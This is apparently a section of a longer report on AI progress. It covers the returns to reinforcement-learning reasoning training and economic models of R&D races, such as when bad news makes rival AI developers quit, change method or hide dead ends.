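o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, a large gain that OpenAI made in under a year with almost no change in pretraining loss. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162. If the two versions have similar scales, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 was roughly 60% as large as that gap. GPT-4.5, despite its size, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o.

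Reasoning training accounts for only part of the 22-point gain. OpenAI presumably improved other parts of its post-training that year, and the scores also reflect inference compute. Lorica attributes "much of the gain" to reinforcement learning, which seems about right. Anthropic's models show that ordinary improvements matter too. According to Faisal, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses and score 130, 133 and 140. Only 3.7 was a reasoning model, so the three points gained from 3.5 to 3.6 came from something else.

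The improvement was also uneven. Epoch AI found that the measures on which progress had sped up were mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. It warned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### The case that returns fall quickly

In October 2025 Ord argued that developers' early gains had required very little extra computation, but that further gains would soon require far more. His argument depends on how little computation reinforcement learning used at first compared with pretraining. If a company's reinforcement learning starts at 1% of its pretraining computation and increases tenfold three times, the first increase adds computation equal to 9% of pretraining, and the third adds 900%.

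| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training computation (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 450% |

If ability rises by a constant amount with each multiplication, each row should bring a similar gain, but the last increase costs a hundred times as much as the first. A chart that xAI showed at the July 2025 launch of Grok 4 suggested that the company had already reached the third row. Ord thought the other leading developers were not far behind.

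He also thought the gains were poor. He estimated from OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning compute had to increase 10,000-fold to match the gains from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. To match a generation of pretraining, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, it would have to increase about a millionfold. No company can afford that once reinforcement learning makes up half the cost.

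Ord's explanation in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) is that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information to learn from. In pretraining, every token of text shows the model whether its prediction was right, which supplies perhaps three bits of information per token for most of the run. In reasoning training, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then receive a single grade. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit, when the model succeeds half the time, and about 0.47 bits when it succeeds 10% of the time. For software tasks that take a million tokens, pretraining supplies millions of times more information per token.

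Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model can learn. One bit about whether a proof works may also be worth more than thousands of bits about the wording of a hasty internet comment, and graders can give partial credit. He predicted that reinforcement learning would produce deep but narrow skill, without the surprising new abilities in unrelated areas that came with each larger pretrained model.

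### What the measurements found

Khatri and colleagues ran the first large public test, using more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They found that the share of problems a model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the starting pass rate, R_C is the pass rate after training computation C, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. With B equal to 1, a model has made 9% of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. The first two of these tenfold increases each add 41% of the total gain, and the third adds 8%. The middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the steady gains on OpenAI's charts don't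 rule out a ceiling at higher levels of computation.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run on a model with eight billion parameters and extended it to 100,000 hours. The actual results followed it closely, so developers can now test a method on a short run before paying for a long one. But the ceiling depended on the training method. Just calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of held-out problems. Larger models also had higher ceilings.

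Later work tied the results of reinforcement learning more closely to pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's pretraining loss strongly determined its starting reward, though how fast the reward then improved was harder to predict. Reward rose about linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute over the range measured, but the paper warned against reading this as unbounded improvement.

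Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. If it only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had, pretraining limits what the model can achieve. Pachocki leans toward this view, describing methods other than pretraining as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

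Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found evidence on both sides. They trained open models on 48,000 mathematics problems, then measured how often each model solved a problem on the first attempt and within 1,024 attempts. Training usually raised the first-attempt rate but lowered the rate within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics, so the models became more reliable but solved a narrower range of problems. For one model, both rates rose on BoxNet, a puzzle it had rarely solved before training. Its success rate increased from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

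The researchers found that after training, that model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen is a small sample, so the original model might have produced many of those strategies eventually. The experiment does support Ord's worry about narrowness. Training on mathematics reliably improved performance in mathematics, but the scores of two models trained on identical problems moved in opposite directions on many other tasks.

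None of these experiments settles how far the method scales. Khatri and colleagues checked their predictions over a two- to threefold increase in computation. Cheng and colleagues' curves predicted results well up to about twice the computation in mathematics, but less reliably in coding and planning. Ord's argument is about ten-thousandfold or millionfold increases. The S-curves also describe a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and developers keep changing both.

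### Where matters stood in late 2026

Progress did not slow in the way Ord's argument implied it might. Epoch's index rose by 7.4 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 the following June, or about 1.2 points a month, compared with an average of 0.9 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 Pro. The scores have margins of error of about three points, so the safe conclusion is only that the pace held up.

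That doesn't refute Ord on reinforcement learning itself, because OpenAI's pretraining recovered in early 2026 and contributed to the later models. He had also allowed for one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5. His case was weaker in assuming that methods would stay the same. According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations each, at most about five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Anthropic's gains therefore cannot have required anything like a millionfold increase in computation. Better algorithms, data and training tasks produced much of the improvement.

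Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 was the same one-off effect of large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI had experienced in 2024. If that is right, the method gave each company a single lasting increase in pace, which shows no sign yet of fading. In that case, the industry cannot expect another such increase from the method now that every leading developer has adopted it.

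Pretraining and reasoning training are most likely complements. Reinforcement learning sustained OpenAI's progress through two years of flat pretraining because it started from a tiny base and because GPT-4o was already good enough to learn from its own attempts. It probably could not do so as cheaply if pretraining stalled again, because developers would already be spending heavily on it.

### What changed for competition

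Any company that already had a good pretrained model could now enter the reasoning race cheaply. DeepSeek matched o1 on mathematics after spending a few hundred thousand dollars on computing. Staying at the frontier costs much more. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, Anthropic now has thousands of training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models practise. Someone has to build and check each one, and the company has evidence that defective environments contributed to some recent incidents.

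Secrecy did little to protect OpenAI's lead in reasoning models. After o1 appeared, Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* reasonably predicted that closely guarded algorithms would let some companies pull ahead. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from its customers, partly for competitive reasons. Yet rivals released their own reasoning models within about five months. Google released an experimental one in December 2024, R1 followed in January and jolted the stock market, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. Evidently, knowing that the method worked gave competitors much of what they needed to reproduce it.

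Followers could move even faster by training on a leader's answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47%. Full-scale reasoning training spread more slowly, if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic reached that scale about a year after OpenAI.

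Costs also moved from training to use. A company pays for pretraining once, however many customers it has, but it pays for long answers every time. If a service spends $10 million a year on computing to answer users' questions, and reasoning makes the answers 30 times as long, the bill rises to at least $300 million. Doubling the number of questions would double that. A company with few chips may therefore match the leader's best score on a benchmark of a hundred problems but be unable to offer the same performance to millions of customers.

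## When does bad news make rivals quit a race?

Rivals quit a race when another year of effort costs more than it is likely to bring in. How much bad news it takes to make them quit depends on the prize, the running costs and the number of competitors. Economists have worked this out for races in which nobody knows at the start whether the goal is reachable.

### A race with one approach

Suppose several firms pursue the same breakthrough by the same approach, which either works or doesn't. Each firm pays c per year while it stays in the race, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize V. If the approach works, each firm has an arrival rate λ, its chance per unit of time of making the breakthrough. If it doesn't, none can succeed. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) analysed this race in *Contests for Experimentation*, a study of how to design prizes for inventions.

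Let p be the firms' shared belief that the approach works. Over a short period dt, a firm that stays pays c·dt and wins V with probability pλ·dt. Staying pays as long as pλV is at least c, so the firm quits once p falls below the cutoff belief:

$$p^* = \frac{c}{\lambda V}$$

The firm only has to decide whether next month is worth paying for. If it isn't, no later month will be either, because the belief can only fall while nobody succeeds.

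The belief falls because a lack of success is itself evidence. If the approach works, the chance that N firms all fail for t years is e^(−Nλt). If it doesn't work, they are certain to fail. Bayes' rule therefore shrinks the odds that the approach works by that factor:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{-N\lambda t}$$

Bad news can make rivals quit even if firms don't publish their failures. A firm that had succeeded would have claimed the prize, so rivals can infer from a firm's silence that it hasn't succeeded.

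Suppose two firms each spend $5 billion a year pursuing a $100 billion prize, with an arrival rate of 0.5 a year and a starting belief of 80%. They quit when the belief falls to 5/(0.5 × 100), or 10%. The odds start at 4 to 1 and must fall to 1 to 9, a factor of 36. With two firms, the odds shrink by e^(−t), so this takes ln 36, or about 3.6 years. The belief drops to 60% after one year, 35% after two and 17% after three. By the time both firms quit, they have spent about $36 billion between them.

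The firms seldom quit by mistake. In this example, they have a 78% chance of succeeding before they give up, a 20% chance of having pursued an approach that could not work, and a 2% chance of abandoning one that would have worked.

### What a bad report does

Firms can also learn from public news. Suppose a report is four times as likely to appear if the approach doesn't work as if it does. Each such report divides the odds that the approach works by four. If firms start with a belief of 0.8 that it works, one report lowers that belief to 0.5 and a second lowers it to 0.2. A third lowers it to about 0.06, below the cutoff, and both firms quit at once. With two firms racing, each report lowers the odds as much as 1.4 years without success.

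Three independent reports of this strength, published as close together as the news stories of November 2024, would have ended the example race within a week. But a factor of four was probably too high for those stories, because training runs often disappoint even when an approach works. Reports that share sources also count for less than the same number of independent reports.

Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, tested a two-round version on 56 people. Participants could give up $6 to draw a chip from a bag, and a green chip was worth $40. There was an 80% chance that the bag held green chips. In one setup, three quarters of the chips in a bag with green chips were green, so each failed draw divided the odds that the bag held any by four, as in the example. When the winner took the whole prize, participants were about 43 percentage points less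 likely to try again if they knew that both they and their rival had failed than if they knew only of their own failure.

A rival's failure did discourage people, but they still entered too often. When even a good bag had only one green chip in 20, about two thirds entered, giving up $6 for a draw worth at most $1.60 on average. If managers behave similarly, real firms will stay in the race past the cutoff.

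### Cutting back before quitting

In the simple model, a firm spends c or nothing. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) lets firms choose how much to invest. As time passes without success, the firms in this model become more pessimistic, cut their research spending and may leave the race. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) modelled a similar race without such learning, and its firms worked harder as time went on. The results differ because firms in the 1997 model doubt whether the goal is reachable.

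Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* derives a simple formula for a closely related race. A firm's research effort equals the effort it would make if it were sure the approach worked, multiplied by the probability it assigns to the approach working. Spending is proportional to the square of effort. A report that lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.5 therefore cuts the firm's effort by 38% and its spending by 61%, long before any firm quits.

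Whether firms ever quit depends on whether they pay a fixed cost to stay in the race. Hussain points out that firms in Malueg and Tsutsui's model eventually quit because they pay a fixed amount each year to take part. Without that cost, a firm can shrink its project to almost nothing and keep it going forever. Hussain gives the example of cold fusion. After two University of Utah scientists announced in 1989 that they had produced it, laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment. Most failed and lost interest, but a few researchers carried on for years.

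The fixed cost of frontier AI is probably too high for a company to stay in the race on a small budget. It can keep a small research team, but a small training run won't produce a model that competes with the leaders.

### More rivals and larger prizes

In the simple model, the cutoff is the same for any number of rivals, because two firms almost never succeed at the same moment. But firms reach it sooner when there are more of them, because each year without success is then stronger evidence that the approach is a dead end. In the example, a lone firm would persist for 7.2 years, two firms for 3.6, four for 1.8 and eight for 0.9.

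The firms do 7.2 firm-years of research in total every time, so the chance of success stays at 78%. Halac and colleagues prove that, in such races generally, extra rivals make firms quit sooner without making the breakthrough less likely.

The number of rivals has a less consistent effect on spending. Malueg and Tsutsui found that firms facing more rivals tend to invest more at any given level of belief, but their beliefs also change at a different rate, so spending isn't higher throughout in races with more firms or in races with fewer. In Hussain's version, having more rivals increases each firm's effort early on and reduces it later.

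A larger prize lowers the cutoff in proportion. The table keeps everything else in the two-firm example the same.

| Prize | Cutoff belief | Years without success before both quit | Bad reports needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 40% | 1.8 | 2 |
| $100 billion | 10% | 3.6 | 3 |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 6.0 | 5 |
| $10 trillion | 0.1% | 8.3 | 6 |

With a $10 trillion prize, the firms continue until they are 99.9% sure that the approach is hopeless. News is rarely that conclusive, so firms rarely quit when the prize is very large. However, Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, found that firms pursuing relatively valuable products might stop too early in a two-stage race.

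A large prize also has less effect if costs have grown with it. The four biggest spenders on AI infrastructure each plan to invest about $180 billion in 2026, and Mills put the amount at stake in AI at $7 trillion. Those figures give a cutoff of 5% with an arrival rate of 0.5 and 26% with an arrival rate of 0.1. If the winner could expect only a tenth of the $7 trillion, the cutoff would be 51% even with an arrival rate of 0.5. These inputs are crude, but they suggest that the size of the AI market does not by itself rule out exit. Companies are likely to ignore almost any bad news if the winner will take nearly everything, but not if the market will be shared.

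### When a rival makes progress

A rival's progress can also be good news about the approach. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) studies how a firm reacts when its rival completes an intermediate stage. The firm is less likely to win because it is now behind, but it has also learned that the work may be easier than it feared.

For example, suppose a breakthrough takes two steps, and only the first might be impossible. Two firms work equally fast on both steps, and neither quits. If the first step is possible, each firm has a 50% chance of winning while they are level. Once one firm completes the first step, the other has a 50% chance of catching up before the leader finishes the second. If it catches up, it again has a 50% chance of winning, so its overall chance is 25%.

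If the trailing firm had thought the first step was 20% likely to be possible, its rival's success raises its overall chance of winning from 10% to 25%. If it had thought the step was 80% likely to be possible, its chance falls from 40% to 25%. So a rival's success encourages a firm that was close to quitting and discourages one that was confident. In earlier models, where everyone knew the goal was reachable, the trailing firm slowed down or dropped out.

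The rush of rival reasoning models that followed o1 looks like a case of encouragement.

Choi assumed that firms cannot hide their progress. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) lets firms choose whether to disclose it. A firm that completes the first stage early announces it to secure the reward for that stage. A firm that completes it late keeps quiet, because by then its rival is doubtful and an announcement would stop that rival from quitting.

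Under secrecy, the number of rivals also affects the total amount of research. In Song and Zhao's example with expensive research, two firms together do 15% less before quitting than a lone firm would, because each fears that the other has already succeeded. When research is cheap, they do about 3% more. AI developers have strong reasons to announce successes because they need customers and investors, so Choi's assumption probably fits them better than it fits most industries.

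### Slower progress is different from failure

In these models, bad news is evidence that an approach may never work. A scaling slowdown usually means only that progress will take longer or cost more. In the model, these correspond to a lower arrival rate and a higher cost, which have different effects.

The next table changes only the arrival rate in the two-firm example.

| Arrival rate per year | Cutoff belief | Years without success before both quit |
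|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 6.9 |
| 0.0625 | 80% | 0 |

Slower progress makes the race last longer, until progress is so slow that no firm wants to start. When success is less likely in any given year, each year of work is worth less, so firms need more confidence to continue. But a year without success also lowers their confidence less, because they expected success to take a long time. Halac and colleagues prove that slower progress can either lengthen or shorten the race.

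The timing of the news matters too. If the arrival rate halves when the belief has already fallen to 15%, the cutoff rises to 20%, so both firms leave immediately. The same news at the start of the race would have prolonged it by about two years.

Higher costs make firms quit sooner. Under the 2020 scaling law, cutting error by another 10% takes 8.2 times as much computation. If the annual cost in the example rose by the same factor, from $5 billion to $41 billion, the cutoff would be 82%. The firms' starting belief is 80%, so they would quit without any evidence against the approach. AI companies are therefore more likely to quit because the next step costs too much than because they doubt that scaling works.

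### Do these conditions hold in AI?

In the simple model, firms quit because there is only one approach, they save money by leaving, they share the same beliefs, and the prize is fixed. None of these assumptions describes AI well, although companies that quit can save at least some of their costs.

The assumption that there was only one approach was already false when the bad news arrived, because a company that lost faith in larger pretraining runs could move its money to reasoning training instead of quitting the race.

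The cost c includes only what a firm saves by leaving. If $4 billion of the example's $5 billion a year is rent the firm must pay even if it leaves, c is $1 billion and the cutoff falls from 10% to 2%. Two such firms would continue for 5.3 years instead of 3.6. AI companies can cancel future chip orders more easily than they can recover money spent on a finished data centre. Debt also complicates the decision.

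AI companies hold different beliefs because each sees its own training results and little of its rivals'. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, modelled two firms that each start with private evidence and see only whether the other is still racing. Each takes the other's staying in as a sign that its rival has seen encouraging evidence. When one quits, the other realises that the evidence was worse than it had assumed, and may quit at once, wishing it had done so sooner. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. If the firms shared their information, the less efficient one would normally quit first and the other would carry on alone for a while.

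They cite the race to build "fifth-generation" computers, which relied on massive parallelism, as an example of research that many teams took up and then dropped. Programmes in Japan, the United States, Britain and Europe began in the mid-1980s and ended in the early 1990s, after the few machines they produced failed commercially. The teams quit at around the same time, as the model predicts, but everyone could see that the machines weren't selling, so private evidence may have had nothing to do with it.

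If AI companies are in a similar position, a long period without departures would be poor evidence that they are all confident. One prominent departure could then set off several others, but only if rivals notice it. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) describes how a firm that cannot see its rival's setbacks or exit may quit too late, or even win a race for a doomed project. OpenAI's retreat from larger pretraining runs in 2025 was nearly silent, and outsiders had to infer it from estimates of computing power.

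The prize can also change. If it grew by half every year in the two-firm example, the firms would stay in the race for about 6.2 years instead of 3.6, because the growing reward would partly offset their falling confidence. The runner-up's reward also matters. Reinganum found that firms work less hard when imitators are well rewarded, and AI developers have copied each other's advances within months.

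For governments, much of the value of winning may come from avoiding defeat. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion and losing to a rival would do $400 billion of damage. A government that expects its rival never to stop gains $500 billion by getting there first, so its cutoff is 2%. If the rival has already left, there is no defeat to avoid and the cutoff is 10%. With a belief of 5%, based on the same technical evidence, the government would stay in the race if it expected its rival never to stop, but quit if the rival had already left.

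## When does bad news make rivals change method and keep racing?

Rivals change method and keep racing when they know another way to win the same prize and it is still worth the cost. In that case, bad news about the favoured method slows the race, but not all rivals drop out. Economists have written less about this choice than about how much firms spend, but several models cover it.

### Two methods and one prize

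Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, analysed a race between two firms that ends with the first breakthrough. Each firm can use either of two methods. The established method brings the breakthrough at a known rate, λ₀. The innovative method either brings it at a faster rate, λ₁, or never succeeds for either firm, and the firms don't know in advance which is true. Each firm has a fixed research budget, can change method at any time, and can see which method its rival is using.

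Let p be the firms' shared belief that the innovative method works. A firm using it has a chance of pλ₁ a year of making the breakthrough, compared with λ₀ for the established method. Equal firms therefore use the innovative method until the belief falls to

$$p_{\text{switch}} = \frac{\lambda_0}{\lambda_1}$$

Trying an uncertain method usually has an extra benefit, because a success shows that the method is worth using again. Here the first success ends the race, so that knowledge has no use, and each firm can pick whichever method is more likely to succeed this month. Das and Klein prove that equal firms do this no matter how the winner and loser divide the reward, and that no other timing for switching methods would bring the breakthrough sooner on average.

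In the earlier two-firm example with one approach, the firms started with an 80% belief that the approach could work. Each firm had an arrival rate of 0.5 a year and costs of $5 billion a year. Suppose the firms also have an established method with a rate of 0.1. They switch to it when their belief in the first approach falls to 0.1/0.5, or 20%. The odds must fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16. At the firms' combined arrival rate of 1 a year, this takes ln 16, or about 2.8 years.

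Over those years, the firms' combined chance of success drops from 0.8 a year to 0.2, then stays there because the established method's prospects don't get worse with use. Spending remains $10 billion a year throughout, despite the drop.

Three quarters of such races end before the firms switch. In the rest, the breakthrough takes another five years on average, so the race lasts about 7.8 years and costs $78 billion. With only one approach, the same firms would have quit after 3.6 years, having spent $36 billion.

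It also makes the firms drop the failing method sooner, when their belief that the method works falls to 20% instead of 10%. At the start of the race, two bad reports would be enough to make them switch, compared with the three it took to make them quit, if each report is four times as likely to appear when the method doesn't work.

### Another route or another business

In many economic models, the safe alternative is a project outside the race that pays a known amount, so a firm that gives up the risky method also gives up the race. Das and Klein point out that the results change sharply when the safe alternative is instead another route to the same prize.

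Suppose the two firms have no established method, but each could earn $5 billion a year after costs by renting its computers to other businesses, now or after the race. Staying in the race is worth 0.5 × $100 billion × p, minus the $5 billion cost. That exceeds $5 billion only while p is above 20%, so the firms leave when their belief falls to 20%, after 2.8 years. If they had an established method, they would have switched to it at that same point and kept racing.

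So how AI companies would otherwise spend the money matters at least as much as how pessimistic they have become about a method.

A company can also leave for a different race. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) modelled a fixed number of researchers who move between problems with different rewards, and found that too many crowd into the "hot" ones. In such an economy, total research spending can hold steady while one race loses most of its competitors. Steady spending by AI companies would therefore be weak evidence that the race was continuing, unless we also knew they were still pursuing the same goal.

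### How good the fallback must be

Das and Klein's firms pay nothing to use either method, so they never have a reason to stop. The $5 billion a year in the example supplies one. Once both firms have switched, each expects to gain λ₀V a year, where V is the prize, and pays c. They stay as long as

$$\lambda_0 V > c$$

This test is an addition to Das and Klein's model, but it has a precedent. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) assume the same condition in a race between users of an old and a new technology. This allows Kim and Poggi to ignore exit. If the prize is too small to meet the condition, the firms in their model do no research.

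In the example, λ₀V is $10 billion a year and c is $5 billion, so the firms carry on. The table varies only the quality of the fallback.

| Fallback's rate per year | Belief at which firms drop the first method | Years until then | What they do next | Average further wait for a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 1.4 | Switch | 2 years |
| 0.10 | 20% | 2.8 | Switch | 5 years |
| 0.06 | 12% | 3.4 | Switch | 8.3 years |
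| 0.04 | 10% | 3.6 | Quit | None comes |

Even a poor fallback method is enough to keep the race going. At a success rate of 0.06 a year, a firm working alone would need almost 17 years on average to succeed, yet neither firm leaves. If the prize were $1 trillion, any chance of success better than one in 200 a year would be enough to keep both firms racing.

With spending of about $180 billion a year and a prize of $7 trillion, the largest AI companies would need a fallback method with at least a 2.6% chance of success each year to justify staying in the race. If the winner could expect only a tenth of that prize, they would need a 26% chance, which is high for a second-best method. A company tied to long leases would accept a worse fallback because it would save less by leaving.

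### Weaker firms and failing methods

Das and Klein's more surprising result concerns firms that differ in ability. Suppose that, if the innovative method works, the stronger firm's success rate with it is 0.5 and the weaker firm's is 0.25. Both have a rate of 0.1 with the established method. Judging only by its own chances, the weaker firm should switch to the established method when its belief that the innovative one works falls to 0.1/0.25, or 40%. In the model, the point at which it switches depends on how the winner and loser divide the reward. Solving Das and Klein's equations with an interest rate of 5% gives these results.

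| Winner's share of the reward | Belief at which the weaker firm switches | Years until then |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 0.9 |
| 60% | 40% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 34% | 2.7 |
| 100% | 33% | 2.8 |

The stronger firm switches at 20% in every row.

If the firms share the reward equally, the weaker firm gains as much from its rival's breakthrough as from its own. The weaker firm's failed attempts would only discourage the rival, which is more likely to succeed, so the weaker firm stops trying early.

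A weaker firm that gets nothing for coming second has the opposite incentive. Its rival is better at the innovative method, but the two are equal at the established one. Each time the weaker firm fails at the innovative method, both firms become more pessimistic about it, and the stronger firm switches sooner to the established method, where it has no advantage. In the winner-takes-all row, the weaker firm persists five months longer than its own chances justify, which leads its rival to switch about two months earlier.

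This delays the breakthrough, but so does standing aside too early. In the example, the breakthrough comes soonest when the winner receives 60% of the reward, because the weaker firm then bases its decision on its own chances of success.

A weaker firm can discourage the leader by persisting with a failing method only if the leader sees its failures and takes them as evidence about the method. AI companies see little of each other's training runs, and a leader might blame a weaker rival's failure on bad engineering. Weaker AI companies may well persist too long with a failing method, but probably not mainly to discourage the leader.

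### Falling behind and taking long shots

Das and Klein's model cannot show whether bad news makes firms race harder, because it assumes fixed spending, which is $10 billion a year in the example. In Hussain's race, where firms choose their effort in proportion to their belief, a fall in that belief from 80% to 20% would cut spending by 94%. A fallback with a known rate would stop the decline at that point but would not reverse it.

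*Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews 2016) models two firms that compete to make successively better versions of a product, each choosing both its method and its effort. With the standard method, catching up costs more the further behind a firm is, because the firm must first master what the leader already knows. A "crazy" method is less likely to succeed, but it uses such different skills that its cost doesn't depend on how far behind the firm is. One success with either method puts the follower in the lead.

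A follower close enough to the leader uses the standard method. Beyond a certain gap, it switches to the long shot and keeps using it until it succeeds. Without the long shot, a follower far enough behind would give up, but with it, the follower's effort stays constant however far ahead the leader gets.

Andrews gives the example of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. In the mid-1980s, most scientists expected organic compounds to superconduct at the highest temperatures. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, instead tried a class of metal oxides called perovskites and far exceeded the temperature record. Neither was an expert in organic compounds, so they would have needed years to catch up on the conventional route. But people remember this case because their unlikely approach worked.

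A long shot can keep a distant follower in the race, but it can also make the race less intense when the firms are close. In Andrews's simulations, making the long shot slightly cheaper reduced both firms' effort when they were close together. The follower worked less hard to avoid falling behind because doing so was now less damaging, and the leader had less to gain from pulling away because that would no longer discourage its rival.

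Other models support the idea that laggards take different risks from leaders. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson found that patient competitors play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, competitors choose only how to divide fixed resources, and the laggard picks a less promising path because it differs from the leader's. Copying the leader would leave the gap about the same. The less promising path usually leaves the laggard further behind, but gives it some chance of overtaking.

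In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), where competitors can drop out at any time, a follower stays in the race only while it is not far behind and a risky move could still bring it level. If chance is removed from that move, even a tiny lead makes the follower drop out.

A scaling slowdown that stalled one company but not its rivals would push that company towards an unproven method. If the slowdown stalled every company equally, the gaps between them would stay the same, and these models give no reason to expect a rush to unproven methods.

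A rival's success can also send a firm back to an older method. Suppose that, in Kim and Poggi's race, the old technology takes ten years on average, while the new one takes four years to discover and another four to turn into a product. Both firms start by looking for the new technology. Once one finds it, the other can keep looking, with a 50% chance of finding it before the leader finishes and then a 50% chance of winning, or 25% overall. It has a better chance, 29%, if it goes back to the old technology.

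### Hiding a dead end

All of this changes if firms can hide what they have learned. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, modelled two firms that start on a risky line of research and can switch to a safe one with a smaller prize or leave altogether. Each firm announces its successes but keeps its dead ends secret. A firm that discovers a dead end moves to the safe line without telling its rival, which continues with research that cannot succeed.

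In this model, a firm reaches a result on the risky line at the same average speed whether the line is good or bad, so it learns nothing from its own lack of results. But its rival's silence is evidence that the line is bad, because a rival would announce a success but not a dead end. This evidence is stronger when the rival is faster. The weaker firm therefore loses confidence first and moves to the safe line after a fixed time, even if neither firm has found a dead end. The stronger firm stays until it has a result.

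Akcigit and Liu worked through an example with figures based on the drug industry. Firms choose between a safe line of research worth $87 million and a risky line that has a 17% chance of being good and could yield a $1.4 billion drug. The weaker firm gives up the risky line after 36 months, by which time its estimate of that chance has fallen to about 6%. Because the firms repeat each other's dead ends and switch early, each successful risky drug costs an average of $499 million in research, compared with $382 million if they shared everything.

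If the safe line of research has no value as a fallback, a firm loses nothing by announcing a dead end. If the safe line is worth even one dollar more than it costs, secrecy becomes the better choice, and the total value of the research falls by 12%. A real company wouldn't keep a secret to gain one dollar, and the result assumes that firms have no other reason to speak or stay silent. But the incentive is real when the fallback is valuable. A company that has found one method failing and another working benefits from every month its rivals spend on the first. OpenAI's quiet retreat from larger pretraining runs could have given it this advantage, whatever its motive.

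The weaker firm changes method first in both Akcigit and Liu's model and Das and Klein's. In Akcigit and Liu's, it switches too early because it mistakes a rival's slow progress for a dead end the rival is hiding. In Das and Klein's, everyone can see the weaker firm's failures. When the winner takes most of the reward, that firm switches too late because it wants the stronger firm to see it fail. AI companies hide most of their failures, so they seem more likely to give up on a method too early than too late.

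The race in Akcigit and Liu's model also has a clear end. If a firm on the risky line sees its rival succeed on the safe line before the date when the weaker firm would switch anyway, it knows that the rival found the risky line to be a dead end. Both firms then leave, because the safe prize that served as a fallback has been won and the risky line has no prize.

### When the fallback is uncertain too

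Das and Klein's firms know exactly how good their established method is. AI companies rarely know this about an alternative.

Chatterjee and Evans (2004), in *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure*, studied a race between two firms with two possible projects, exactly one of which is right, so bad news about one is good news about the other. Suppose each firm would succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year while working on the right project, and both start out 80% sure it is the first. If both always work on the likelier project and neither succeeds, they reach even odds after 1.4 years and can then take one project each. Their combined expected success rate never falls below 0.5 a year, so they always have something worth trying.

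Chatterjee and Evans found that the firms choose efficiently if the projects differ only in how likely each is to be right. If the projects also differ in other ways, such as cost, too many or too few firms may pursue the same one.

Their assumption that one project must be right rules out the case that matters most for a general slowdown, in which both fail. Suppose instead that the fallback in the two-firm example is 50% likely to work, with a rate of 0.2 if it does. At the start, this fallback looks exactly as good as the established method with a rate of 0.1, but it may turn out not to work. If the firms always use whichever method looks better, they turn to the fallback after 2.8 years, as before, and then divide their work between the two as both look less promising. After about 6.3 years without success, neither method is worth its cost, and both firms quit.

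A fallback that might not work mostly delays the point at which rivals give up. The chance that all of them eventually do is 15%, compared with 22% when there is only one approach and zero when the fallback is certain to work eventually.

The fallback method may also depend on the first one, as reasoning training depends on a good pretrained model, so bad news about the first might lower the fallback's value too. Das and Klein leave this out by giving the established method a fixed rate, whatever happens to the innovative one.

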